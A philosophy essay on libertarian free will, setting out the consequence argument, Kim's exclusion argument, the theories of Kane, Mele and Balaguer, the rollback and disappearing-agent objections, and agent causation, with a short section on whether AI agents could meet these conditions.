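# Libertarian free will, the science of consciousness, and whether machines can be agents

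## Free will, determinism and agency: what the dispute is about

Free will is the kind of control over one's choices and actions that people have in mind when they say a decision was up to someone. Philosophers have argued for roughly two thousand years about what this control is and whether anyone has it. Much of the argument concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human choices. Libertarians (unrelated to the political doctrine) hold that people have free will and that they could not have it if determinism were true. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame or praise.

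### One evening's choice

An example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) illustrates the problem. Anna has a free evening and wants both to read and to watch a film. After a minute's thought, she picks up her book.

If determinism is true, a complete description of the universe at some moment long before Anna's birth, together with a complete statement of the laws of nature, logically entails that she reads tonight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) gives the standard definition in these terms. This definition does not imply that anyone could predict what Anna will do, or that her minute of thought makes no difference. If she had not chosen to read, she would not, other things being equal, have picked up the book, and this is true even if earlier causes fixed her choice. Philosophers on both sides think it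 is plainly a mistake to say that fate carries her to the book whatever she decides. Determinism also differs from the claim that every event has a cause, since a cause may make its effect likely without guaranteeing it. Whether our universe is deterministic is an open question. Some people think quantum physics has shown that it is not, and others dispute this.

Suppose Anna says the next day that she could have watched the film. If she is right, she met what philosophers call the condition of alternative possibilities, meaning that she could have done something other than what she did. Philosophers disagree about what "could have" means here. Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and many later compatibilists read it as a conditional, so that Anna could have watched the film if it is true that she would have, had she chosen to. Freedom in that sense is compatible with determinism. But this reading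 counts some people as able to do things they cannot do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Luke, an agoraphobic who cannot bring himself even to choose to go outside. He would go if he chose to, yet he is plainly unable to go. Incompatibilists, who think determinism rules out free will, therefore require more. On their "all-in" reading, Anna could have watched the film only if her watching it was possible with everything up to the moment of choice exactly as it was. In a deterministic world, she could not have done otherwise in this sense, because the past and the laws of nature together allow only one continuation.

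The other condition philosophers place on free will is sourcehood, which means that the action must originate in the agent and not merely in causes that passed through the agent. If a hypnotist had planted Anna's decision to read, the cause would have run through her without starting in her. Incompatibilists fear that under determinism every action is like this, since the chain of causes starts before the agent exists. Robert Kane, a leading libertarian, requires that the chain, traced back from the action, end in the agent's own choices and efforts. Compatibilists answer that a chain running through Anna's own reasons and tastes is quite unlike hypnosis, however far back it goes.

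Philosophers disagree about whether someone can meet the second condition without meeting the first. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, argued in 1969 that moral responsibility, at least, does not require alternatives. In a version of his thought experiment involving Anna, a man called Black wants her to read and can take over her brain if she starts to lean towards the film. She never does. She chooses the book for her own reasons, so Black does not intervene. She seems fully responsible for the choice, yet she also seems to have had no alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this convinced most compatibilists, who turned their attention to sourcehood, but not most incompatibilists. Kadri Vihvelin, a compatibilist, is also unconvinced. She argues that Anna keeps the ability to choose the film because Black never uses his power to take it away. Her objection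 seems fair against this simple version, and Frankfurt's defenders have devised more elaborate ones to avoid it.

### The consequence argument

The most influential argument for incompatibilism concerns alternative possibilities. Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, and van Inwagen named it the consequence argument. Informally, if determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither is up to us, so what follows from them is not up to us either. The online text *The Consequence Argument* calls this "a transfer of powerlessness".

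Van Inwagen also gave a formal version of the argument in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). The reference website Information Philosopher and the article *How to Make Beta Better* together reproduce its steps. H stands for the complete state of the world at some time in the distant past, L for the laws of nature, and R for the statement that Anna reads tonight. Nobody has a choice about a statement if it is true and no one can, or ever could, do anything about its being true. The argument needs two rules. Alpha lets us conclude that nobody has a choice about anything that is necessarily true. Beta lets us conclude that nobody has a choice about q if nobody has a choice about p and nobody has a choice about the fact that if p, then q.

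1. If determinism is true, then necessarily, if H and L both hold, R holds.
2. So, necessarily, if H holds, then if L holds, R holds. (This restates step 1.)
3. So nobody has a choice about the fact that if H holds, then if L holds, R holds. (By Alpha.)
4. Nobody has a choice about H, the distant past. (Premise.)
5. So nobody has a choice about the fact that if L holds, R holds. (By Beta.)
6. Nobody has a choice about L, the laws of nature. (Premise.)
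7. So nobody has a choice about R. Anna had no choice about reading. (By Beta.)

Since R could be any truth at all, the conclusion covers everything anyone ever does.

For a time, critics attacked Beta. Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample with an untossed coin. Anna could have tossed it, but nothing she could have done would have made it land heads, so she has no choice about its not landing heads. The same goes for tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that she has no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, which is false, because she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen had to revise his definition of "no choice". The usual repair, as *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* describes it, replaces "would" with "might" in the definition: Anna could have done something such that the coin *might* have landed heads. This restores validity but requires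 stronger premises, though the same article argues that only one of the two needs strengthening. *Incompatibilism proved* (2020) derives a version of Beta from one plausible principle about counterfactuals. It concludes that the two sides should stop arguing about Beta and instead debate whether the distant past and the laws are up to us.

Compatibilists have good reason to object there, and the most influential of them, David Lewis, rejected step 6. He argued in 1981 that "able to break a law of nature" has two meanings. It would be incredible if Anna could do something that itself violated a law or caused a violation. But she may be able to do something such that, *if* she did it, some actual law would have failed to hold. If she had watched the film, things would have gone slightly differently beforehand, in a way the actual laws forbid, but her watching would not have caused that difference.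 If she could have watched the film in a deterministic world, it follows only that she had this weaker ability. Van Inwagen finds even the weaker ability incredible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection, which seems to me harder to answer, using the example of Luke, who has agoraphobia. He can go outside only if he chooses to, and he cannot choose to, so he cannot go outside. Similarly, Anna, in a deterministic world, can watch the film only if the past or the laws of nature differ, and she can do nothing to make them differ. Lewis needs an account of ability on which Luke is unable to go outside but Anna is able to watch the film. Compatibilists have offered several, but the consequence argument has made it difficult to treat incompatibilism as a simple confusion, as many philosophers once did.

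### Three positions and how many hold them

Two questions sort the main views: could free will exist if determinism were true, and do people in fact have it?

| Position | Compatible with determinism? | Do people have it? | Share of philosophers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | Yes | Usually yes | 59.2% |
| Libertarianism | No | Yes | 18.8% |
| Free-will scepticism ("no free will" in the survey) | Usually no | No | 11.2% |
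| Other answers | – | – | 11.4% |

The table says "usually" because views within each camp differ. A compatibilist need not believe that determinism is true, and may think that we lack free will for some unrelated reason. Some sceptics are hard determinists, like the eighteenth-century philosopher Baron d'Holbach, who accepted determinism and concluded that nobody is free. Others, such as Galen Strawson, think free will is impossible for creatures like us whether or not determinism is true. Their view is supported by a worry that every libertarian has to face, that a choice nothing determines looks like a matter of luck. Derk Pereboom, another sceptic, frames the question in terms of basic desert, which means deserving blame or praise simply for having acted, regardless of the effects of the blame or praise. A sceptic of his kind can still support locking up a dangerous man to protect others,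 but denies that the man deserves to suffer for what he did.

The figures come from a survey that Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in full in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They wrote to 7,685 philosophers in late 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one view, so the shares add up to slightly over 100%. The PhilPapers results page for this question, *Free will*, also compares the results with those from 2009, using similar sets of departments. In that comparison, compatibilism rose from 59.1% to 62.8%, while libertarianism fell from 13.8% to 12.8% and the denial of free will from 12.2% to 10.0%.

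I would not use these numbers to decide who is right, and Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that majority views in philosophy tend to be true. The numbers also seem to conflict with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports that incompatibilists dominate the specialist literature on determinism and the ability to do otherwise. This may be partly because the meaning of "compatibilism" has shifted. Since Frankfurt, many philosophers have used the word for the view that moral *responsibility* is compatible with determinism, and someone can hold that view while accepting every step of van Inwagen's argument. The survey question did not distinguish it from the view that the ability to do otherwise is compatible with determinism.

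### A threat that does not depend on determinism

Suppose determinism is false. Anna's freedom may still be in danger, because her decision might do no work. The threat here comes from Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, who set it out in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and elsewhere. Kim's causal exclusion argument holds that if physical causes suffice for an action, mental causes have nothing left to do. Applied to Anna, it goes like this:

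1. Anna's decision to read depends on events in her brain but is not identical with any of them.
2. Her hand's moving towards the book is a physical event, and any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. An event with one sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless two separate causes each happen to be enough (two bullets reaching a heart together).
4. Anna's hand movement is not a coincidence of that sort.
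5. So the brain events cause the movement, and the decision does not.

Chance in the brain does little to avoid this conclusion, because even if physical events fix only the *probability* that her hand moves, the decision still seems to add nothing. Kim's argument also differs from the empirical challenge that began with Benjamin Libet's experiment, in which brain activity built up before people reported deciding to move. Kim's conclusion would follow even if the brain activity and the decision were simultaneous.

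Kim used the argument against philosophers who want the mind to be physical and yet irreducible. One way out is to reject step 1 and say that the decision simply is a brain process, in which case it causes whatever that process causes. Another is to reject step 2 and say that whole organisms or conscious systems have causal powers that their parts lack. A third group of philosophers disputes step 3 by arguing that a cause is whatever makes the difference to an effect. Anna's decision may then qualify better than any exact pattern of firing neurons, since a slightly different pattern that still amounted to deciding to read would have sent her hand to the same book. On this view, what counts as the cause depends largely on the level of description, which is whether one describes a system in terms of particles, neurons or program steps, or beliefs and choices. Much of the disagreement about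 free will in brains and machines is about which of these three replies works.

### Agency, free will and consciousness

Discussions of free will often bring in agency and phenomenal consciousness, though neither need come with it. An intentional agent is a system that acts towards goals on the basis of belief-like and desire-like states. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like for Anna to feel torn between the book and the film.

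A cat stalking a bird is an agent by this definition. It is very probably conscious too, and 88.6% of the philosophers who answered that question in 2020 said that some cats are. But hardly anyone thinks the cat is morally responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, goal-directed behaviour is not enough for blame, because such animals do not understand the moral side of what they do and cannot reflect on their alternatives or on long-term consequences. Consciousness can also occur with very little agency, as when Anna lies half asleep listening to rain. Whether agency can occur without any consciousness is more contentious. A chess program selects moves that serve a goal, but people disagree over whether its internal states are enough like beliefs and desires for it to count as an agent. Most accounts treat free will as agency with something added, but they differ over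 whether the addition is a capacity to reflect and respond to reasons, an undetermined choice, or a special kind of causal power. Only some theories make consciousness part of the addition.

These distinctions now matter in practice because companies build AI systems that they call agents. An AI agent is usually a language model that pursues a task over many steps with tools, memory and planning. Anna could ask one to arrange her evening, and it might compare the options, choose the film and buy the ticket without consulting her again. It would then have selected an action in pursuit of a goal, which is roughly what she does when she chooses for herself. If it buys the wrong ticket, she will want to know who is to blame. The consequence argument applies unusually directly to such a system, because engineers can often restore a program to an earlier state and run it again to see whether it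 does the same thing, which no one can do with Anna. When Bourget and Chalmers asked about machine consciousness, two years before the release of ChatGPT, 3.4% of respondents accepted that some AI systems of the day were conscious, and 39.2% accepted that some future systems would be. The survey had no question about whether a machine could have free will.

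## Libertarian theories that rest on undetermined decisions

On a typical compatibilist account, a person acts freely when her own beliefs, desires and judgements cause her action in the right way. Event-causal libertarians accept most of this and add that these mental events must cause the action without determining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes this as the simplest event-causal libertarian theory. If Anna freely chose the book, her reasons for reading caused her choice, but until she decided there was still a chance that her reasons for watching the film would cause her to choose it instead.

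The theory depends on causes that make their effects likely without guaranteeing them, an idea that became popular only in the twentieth century. An undetermined decision can therefore still have a cause. Kane (2009), in *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, calls confusing "undetermined" with "uncaused" one of the oldest mistakes in the debate about free will.

Event-causal libertarians disagree mainly about where the indeterminism has to be. Kane puts it in the decision itself, while in two-stage models it comes earlier, among the thoughts that lead up to the decision.

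### Kane's businesswoman

Kane begins with the example of a young man on trial for a robbery in which he beat his victim to death. As the court hears how his parents neglected and abused him, some of our anger shifts to them, but we still wonder whether he had any part in becoming the person he is. Kane thinks that depends on whether his upbringing entirely determined his character. To have what Kane calls ultimate responsibility for an action, a person must also be responsible for any cause or motive that was enough by itself to produce it. So if the young man's character made the assault inevitable, he is ultimately responsible for the assault only if his earlier voluntary choices made him at least partly responsible for that character.

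This threatens an infinite regress, because each earlier choice that followed inevitably from his character would require a still earlier one. Kane ends the regress by requiring that some actions in a person's life, which he calls self-forming actions, have no sufficient cause or motive. They may be fairly rare. A woman whose character now leaves her no real alternative to helping a stranger can still help of her own free will, provided she partly made that character through earlier self-forming actions.

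Kane argues that an action can lack a sufficient motive without being an accident. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She is torn between stopping to call for help, out of conscience, and going on to the meeting, out of ambition. Her reasons for each are strong, but too different in kind for her to weigh on a single scale. Kane suggests that a conflict like this stirs up chaos in the relevant regions of her brain, making them sensitive to tiny undetermined events in her neurons, and that the uncertainty she feels corresponds to this physical indeterminacy.

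He then considers how indeterminism affects effort. Suppose you are working on a mathematical problem while undetermined noise in your brain interferes with your concentration. You may fail, but if you succeed, you solved the problem, and the noise was an obstacle you overcame. Similarly, suppose a husband in a rage strikes his wife's favourite glass table, and undetermined events in his nerves leave it open whether the blow will break it. If the table breaks, he can't plausibly blame chance.

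The husband is trying to do only one thing, so if he fails, he fails by chance. According to Kane, the businesswoman is making two efforts at once. Kane pictures two neural networks, each with impulses circulating in feedback loops. Her moral reasons feed one network and her ambitions feed the other. The networks are connected, so that each produces the indeterministic noise that obstructs the other. When one of them reaches a threshold of activation, she has chosen. Whether she chooses to help or to go to the meeting, she has succeeded in doing something she was trying to do, against the resistance of her competing motives. She did it for reasons she accepts as her own, and nobody forced her.

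Kane admits that the noise reduces the agent's control over each individual effort. But the noise comes from her own will, and without it she would have no serious reason to choose the other option. By making one set of motives prevail over the other, her choice also helps form who she is. Kane calls such a choice a "value experiment", meaning that her past permits it without requiring it and only the future can show whether it was right. Over a lifetime, these experiments build the character that produces her more settled actions.

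Critics find the two efforts strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often try to decide *whether* to do something, but that it is unclear what it would mean to try to decide *to do* it, and that trying to make two incompatible choices at once seems irrational. Kane replies that it is usually irrational, but not when each motive is part of who the agent is and she wants to give each a real chance of prevailing. He is also not worried that nobody notices making two efforts, since nobody notices that the brain processes a seen object and its background along separate pathways.

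This comparison seems weakest on responsibility, where Kane most needs it. It shows that a brain can do several things at once without its owner's knowledge, but we don't normally hold people responsible for what their visual system does. The businesswoman's two processes have to be *her* efforts for her to be responsible for the result. Another objection, from *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism*, is that Kane's naturalistic picture of the brain implies that all choices are undetermined, including the settled ones that are supposed to follow from character. If so, he loses the distinction between choices that form a character and choices that express it.

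### Chance before the decision

Two-stage models place chance before the moment of choice. Daniel Dennett sketched one in 1978, although he was a compatibilist and did not think that free will needed it. In his model, chance affects which considerations occur to a person, who then evaluates them and decides on that basis. Alfred Mele, who takes no side between compatibilism and incompatibilism, worked out a much more detailed version.

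According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele divides a considered action into deliberation, a judgement about what is best, a decision and the action itself. The judgement may determine the decision, and the decision may determine the action, but something earlier must be undetermined, such as which of the agent's beliefs come to mind while she deliberates. Mele restricts this to beliefs whose coming to mind she would not control even if determinism were true, so this indeterminism takes away no control she would have had under determinism.

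Suppose it is undetermined whether Anna remembers, during her minute of thought, that tonight is her last chance to see the film. If she remembers, she will judge the film better and choose it; otherwise, she will choose the book. Either way, her own judgement directly produces her decision, which Mele calls proximal control. She also has what he calls ultimate control, because no events outside her, at any time before her decision, suffice to bring it about.

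This model largely avoids the complaint that Anna's decision is random, but it has trouble with van Inwagen's consequence argument, which made incompatibilism attractive. Anna has no choice about whether the memory comes to her, or about the fact that she will choose the film if it does. By the argument's rule Beta, she then has no choice about choosing the film. A defender of the model can reject Beta, but then needs another reason to think that determinism would take away Anna's freedom. Laura Ekstrom once held a related view, in which chance affected how an agent's preferences formed, but has since criticised it and moved the indeterminism to the decision itself.

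### Balaguer's torn decisions

Mark Balaguer also puts the indeterminism in the decision, but his theory doesn't require Kane's double efforts or conflicts of conscience. In *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, Balaguer (2025) presents his view in answer to the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, whose book *Determined* (2023) argues that nobody has free will. Balaguer's view concerns what he calls torn decisions, in which two or more options seem equally good to the agent, she has no conscious belief about which is best, and she chooses while still feeling torn. Someone might choose this way between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, or when a deadline forces her to decide whether to take a job she would love in a city she hates. Balaguer thinks people make a few such decisions a day. He accepts that obvious decisions may be determined, or close to it.

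A determinist can agree that people make torn decisions, since the definition mentions only how the options seem and how the agent feels. The disagreement is over what happens in the brain. Balaguer assumes that every conscious decision is a neural event. For people to have libertarian freedom, at least some of the neural events that are torn decisions must be "wholly undetermined at the moment of choice", which requires two things:

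1. Given the complete state of the world at that moment, all the facts about the past and all the laws of nature, the tied options have roughly equal objective probabilities of being chosen (0.5 each if there are two, a third each if there are three).
2. The choice then occurs without anything else being significantly causally relevant to which of the tied options the agent chooses.

Random events somewhere in the brain are not enough to meet the condition. If an unconscious preference tips someone towards chocolate, her decision is not wholly undetermined, although Balaguer allows that uneven probabilities may leave a lesser degree of freedom. But only the selection between chocolate and vanilla has to be undetermined. Earlier causes may determine that she will make a torn decision, that it will be between those two flavours, and even that the probabilities will be equal.

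Balaguer also has to show that meeting this condition would make a decision free, and not just random. If indeterminism is true, some events send the universe down one possible path when it could have gone down another. If his choice of chocolate was wholly undetermined, then his conscious thought that he would go with chocolate was such an event. He argues that this is what a libertarian should want, because his decision settled the matter and nothing made him decide as he did. Someone may object that the quantum events in his brain settled it, but Balaguer answers that those events were *parts* of the decision. When a baseball breaks a window, the subatomic events that make up the baseball's impact also break it, but these are two descriptions of one cause. His answer identifies a decision with a brain process, as one reply to Kim's exclusion argument does.

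So Balaguer accepts the philosophical claim that such decisions would be free, but suspends judgement on the empirical claim that some exist. A review of his 2010 book *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as saying that there is no good reason to accept or reject the empirical claim. His position in 2025 is the same, and he thinks it is an open question even whether any quantum events are undetermined. Neuroscientists describe the firing of neurons and the release of neurotransmitters as probabilistic, but a probability in a model may reflect the limits of what the modeller knows. To test his condition directly, an experimenter would have to return a brain to exactly the same state many times and observe what it did.

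### A thousand replays of one decision

Van Inwagen imagined this test with God as the experimenter, and used it to argue that indeterminism seems to rule out free will. This is a problem for libertarians like him, who believe in free will and think determinism would rule it out too. Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes the passage from his paper *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and nothing determines which she will do. She tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in before her choice and lets it run again, over and over.

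Van Inwagen supposes that after a hundred replays, which with the original choice make 101 runs, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times. After a thousand replays the totals are 493 and 508. The share of truthful runs has gone from 52.5% to 49.3%. These are the kind of results that a fair coin gives. In *n* tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads typically differs from one half by about 0.5/√*n*, which is 5 percentage points for 101 tosses and 1.6 points for 1,001. Alice's totals are well within that range both times, and with more replays the share would settle ever closer to some fixed value. The argument, known as the rollback argument, then goes as follows:

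1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the share of replays in which she tells the truth will settle down to some value between 0 and 1.
2. So in each replay there is an objective probability, here about 0.5, that she will tell the truth.
3. So what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance.
4. Her original choice came about in the same way as the replays, so it was a matter of chance too.
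5. If it was a matter of chance, it was not an exercise of free will.

The argument also applies when the probability is far from one half. If Alice were honest enough to tell the truth nine times out of ten, she would do so in about 901 of the 1,001 runs, and it would still seem to be chance that a particular run was not among the other 100. The replays only illustrate the more general luck objection. Nothing about Alice or the world before her choice accounts for her telling the truth rather than lying, so according to the objection, the difference is luck and she isn't responsible for it.

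Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, argues that van Inwagen has no right to assume any facts about chances at the start of his argument. Pruss (2022) lists three patterns that a long series of replays might show: the share of one option might settle at an intermediate value, one option might come up every time, or the share might keep changing. If the replays are independent and the option has the same intermediate probability in each, a very long series will almost certainly show the first pattern. But a libertarian can deny that free choices have probabilities at all, and then nothing guarantees that pattern. Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, defends van Inwagen's thought experiment against Buchak. Whoever is right, Balaguer cannot use Buchak's reply, because his definition requires roughly equal probabilities, and the reply fits badly with Kane's appeal to probabilistic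 causation. Balaguer and Kane need to show that a choice can have a probability and still be up to the person who makes it.

Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody counts as exercises of free will. Suppose a device controlled by radioactive decay makes Alice lie or tell the truth, with equal probability. A thousand replays would give much the same totals as a thousand replays of her own undetermined choice. A libertarian has to explain what Alice's choice involves that the device's random outcome lacks.

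### What Kane, Mele and Balaguer reply

Kane would say that this leaves out Alice's effort. In his account, the indeterminism is part of the effort itself, which continues until she chooses, so chance does not take over after the effort ends. In 493 runs she succeeds in an effort to be honest, and in 508 she succeeds in an effort to lie. She may be lucky to succeed, in the sense that she might have failed, but the husband who broke the table was lucky in the same sense, and he was responsible.

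The husband's case helps, however, only because we assume that he raised his arm freely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice's success can make her choice free only if her effort was free, so Kane needs an account of free efforts. He says that people are responsible for their efforts because earlier free choices shaped the character behind them, and because they endorse the outcome. But endorsement comes after the choice, so it cannot explain Alice's control in making it, and the appeal to earlier choices fails for a person's first self-forming action. Kane has also replied to the luck objection that an indeterminate effort cannot be *exactly* the same in two replays. Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji answer that the objection works just as well if the replays are as similar as indeterminacy permits. Fiorello (2025), however, argues that self-forming actions, combined with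 a narrative view of personal identity, undercut the luck objection.

Mele has a different reply for libertarians who want indeterminism at the moment of choice, which is that people influence the probabilities of their own choices. If Alice has lied so often that she now has only a one-in-ten chance of telling the truth, she is partly responsible for those odds. But her first choices as a small child had no earlier free choices to shape their odds. Mele accepts this and points out that small children have only slight responsibility anyway. He gives the example of a boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy, though there was a chance until that moment that he would. Mele says it would be implausible to give the boy no credit at all.

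Most people would probably agree about the boy. But a compatibilist would also give him some credit, without needing indeterminism. If the luck objection works at all, it seems to show that he deserves *no* credit for an undetermined choice, so Mele needs to explain how even a little responsibility begins. His reply also explains Alice's responsibility for the odds better than her responsibility for what she does given those odds. Two people with identical histories could face the same one-in-ten chance, and one could lie while the other told the truth.

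Balaguer can accept the replay totals, because his theory predicts a nearly even split for a torn decision. He denies that the split shows a lack of freedom, because Alice's conscious decision settles the outcome in each run and nothing makes her decide one way rather than the other. This distinguishes her from someone whose choice results from a random event before she decided. The distinction is less effective as an answer to Shabo. Suppose surgeons replaced a small part of Alice's brain with an implant containing the radioactive device, so that its undetermined event was part of her decision. Balaguer's short version of the argument seems to count her as free, yet it is hard to see how she would have any more control than when the device was on a table beside her.

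Even if one of these replies works, the libertarian still has to say what indeterminism adds. In *Chance, Choice, and Control* (2025), Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell defend libertarian free will against the charge that chance weakens control. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on their paper, agrees that evolved organisms have robust causal powers but denies that indeterminism could make the use of those powers any more up to the organism. Libertarians usually answer that indeterminism gives the agent the ability to do otherwise, so that she can exercise her control in two ways instead of one. This is a good answer for someone who already thinks determinism takes that ability away, but it will not persuade a compatibilist. Some critics go further and say that the agent disappears from these theories, since nothing is left for her to do once her reasons have set the probabilities.

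### Actions without causes

Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann respond to the luck problem by denying that a free action needs a cause. Ginet thinks that if earlier events cause an action without determining it, then whether it occurs depends on chance and not on the agent. He holds that a basic action is marked by the agent's feeling as if she is directly making it happen. McCann says that such an action is spontaneous and that being intentional is part of its nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the standard objection that neither account explains the agent's control. A surgeon could produce an event with the right feeling, or even the right kind of built-in intention, by stimulating the brain of someone who had no relevant desire, and this would hardly be an exercise of her agency. McCann can answer that the spontaneity would be missing, but he thinks spontaneity cannot be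 explained in other terms. Non-causal theories also have difficulty explaining what it is to act for a reason. Suppose a woman enters her sleeping friend's room wanting both to fetch her glasses and to wake him. Ginet says she acts only on the first desire if she intends her action to satisfy that desire and doesn't intend it to satisfy the second. But if the desire for her glasses played no part in producing her action, and the desire to wake him did, it is doubtful that she went in to get her glasses.

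### Which of Kane's conditions a machine could meet

Kane does not discuss machines in his 2009 paper, but his conditions have fairly clear consequences for them. Much of his account of the businesswoman describes a structure: two parallel processes each carry one set of reasons and interfere with each other, and she chooses when one of them reaches a threshold. More generally, he describes the agent as a complex, hierarchical system that is sensitive to information and in which the whole can influence its parts. None of this obviously requires living tissue, and engineers could try to build a machine with the same structure.

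Indeterminism is a physical condition, so a machine could also meet it if physics is indeterministic and the machine contains a suitable source of undetermined events. An ordinary pseudo-random number generator would not qualify, because a fixed rule and a starting value determine its output. Adding a genuinely random number at the end of a deliberation would not satisfy Kane either, because he requires the noise that obstructs each effort to come from the competing motive. Whether the random sampling in present-day language models allows for choice is a separate question.

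Ultimate responsibility depends on the agent's history, not on structure. An exact duplicate of the businesswoman, assembled this morning, would have the same networks and feel the same conflict in front of the alley, but she would have done nothing to form her ambition or her conscience. An AI agent whose goals come entirely from its developers' training is in a similar position. So are the citizens in *Walden Two*, the novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner that Kane uses as a warning. They can do whatever they want because behavioural engineers have conditioned them to want only what they can have.

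But a newborn child has no self-made character either, and Kane allows responsibility to build up from slight beginnings. By the same reasoning, a machine could start to acquire responsibility if its motives really conflicted, if its own undetermined efforts resolved the conflict, and if the results changed what it wanted later. A language model whose parameters stay fixed during use does not clearly meet the last condition, although an AI agent's stored memories may affect how it acts afterwards. Someone would still have to show that the machine's competing processes were efforts and wants, which its wiring alone does not establish. Balaguer's theory also requires consciousness, because an agent makes a torn decision only if it feels torn. A machine without phenomenal consciousness therefore could not make one, even if it selected between two equally good options by an undetermined process.

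## Theories that make the agent or the organism the cause

Pereboom thinks that event-causal libertarians have a deeper problem than luck. On their theories, an agent's reasons cause her decision without determining it, and nothing else causes it. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, argues that this leaves the agent with nothing to do at the very point where the decision should depend on her. Applied to Kane's businesswoman, who must either help the victim in the alley or go on to her meeting, the argument goes like this:

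1. Her moral reasons for stopping and her self-interested reasons for going on are equally strong.
2. So the events that could cause her decision, which all consist in her having these reasons, make the two decisions equally probable.
3. So these events do not settle which decision occurs.
4. If event-causal libertarianism is true, only events can cause a decision.
5. So nothing settles which decision occurs. She therefore does not settle it, and she lacks the control that moral responsibility requires.

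The balance need not be exact. Even if her conscience made it 80% likely that she would stop, her reasons would still leave open whether she did. Pereboom uses "settling" to mean determining which action occurs and making the difference as to which one does.

Balaguer answers that the agent settles which decision occurs by making it, and the philosopher Randolph Clarke answers similarly. Nothing before the decision settles this, as every libertarian should expect. Pereboom replies that this use of "settle" is harmless but has nothing to do with control. In that sense, a coin's landing heads also settles whether it lands heads. Event-causal libertarians believe that agents control their decisions through the causes of those decisions, and a decision does not cause itself. Balaguer could give up the idea that control is causal, but then he would have a non-causal theory like Ginet's and would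 have to explain what control consists in.

Mele objects that people make decisions and their mental states do not. If Sam sinks a free throw, it would be odd to say that his beliefs, intentions and skills sank it. Pereboom agrees, but thinks this is only a fact about how we talk. An event-causal theorist may say that Sam sank the shot, provided she adds that events in Sam did all the causing. But when the theorist lists the corresponding events in the businesswoman, they still don't settle what the businesswoman decides. Mele criticised Pereboom's argument in *On Pereboom’s Disappearing Agent Argument* (2017) and returned to it in *On a Disappearing Agent Argument* (2024), where he concentrates on the notion of settling. That focus seems right, because if settling requires a cause beyond the agent's reasons, event-causal theories fail by definition, and Pereboom needs an independent argument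 that responsibility requires settling of this kind.

David Velleman, a philosopher of action, suggests that the agent's desire to act on the best reasons plays her role in a decision by adding its force to one motive or another. But when the reasons are equally good, that desire favours neither option and so cannot break the tie. Ekstrom assigns the agent's role to preferences that she has formed without coercion and that survive her reflection. Pereboom answers that the businesswoman could have two such preferences, equally strong, and still settle what to do.

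### A cause that is not an event

Agent-causal libertarians reject step 4. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that an agent has power over what his own will decides, and Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher, revived the idea in the 1960s. On this view, the person, rather than an event in the person, causes a free action. Philosophers call a persisting thing, such as a stone or a person, a substance. When we say that a stone broke a window, we usually mean that an event, the stone's striking the glass, caused the glass to break. Chisholm denied that "she caused her decision" is likewise shorthand for saying that an event caused it.

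Agent causation fills the gap in the businesswoman's case. Her reasons leave the decision open, and she settles it by causing one decision rather than the other. *Reductionism, Agency and Free Will* (2015) defends agent causation by arguing that an undetermined decision need not be chancy and uncontrolled if the agent, as an irreducible substance, originates it. Some philosophers add that this is how acting feels. Terry Horgan points out that when you raise your arm, you experience yourself as moving it, rather than experiencing a wish that makes it rise. But this is weak evidence about the real causes, since a chain of events in the brain could presumably produce the same feeling.

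The American philosopher Timothy O'Connor has tried to explain how a physical creature could have such a power. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, quote his description of it as "at once causally dependent on microphysically-based structural states and yet ontologically primitive". Anna has the power only because her brain has a certain structure, but the power is not a combination of the powers of her neurons or atoms. On O'Connor's account, Anna herself causes her decision, and her reasons make her more or less inclined to cause a particular one.

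Clarke combined agent causation with the event-causal theory in *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* (2003). The businesswoman's reasons cause her decision without determining it, and she causes it too. Because her reasons are among the causes, the view easily explains how she acts for a reason. But agent causation can then seem like an afterthought. *The libertarian predicament* objects that the main agent-causal theories treat it as merely an extra factor that turns an intentional action into a free one. If people can act intentionally without this factor, the libertarian still has to show why freedom needs it, or needs indeterminism. Clarke did not endorse the combined view. He concluded that the arguments, on balance, count against the possibility that substances cause anything in this irreducible way.

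### Timing, luck and coincidence

One of those arguments goes back to the British philosopher C. D. Broad in 1934. Suppose Anna picks the book at 8.15. An event happens at a particular time, so it can help explain when its effect happened. But Anna had already existed for decades. If she is the whole cause of her choice, why did it happen at 8.15 rather than at 8.10?

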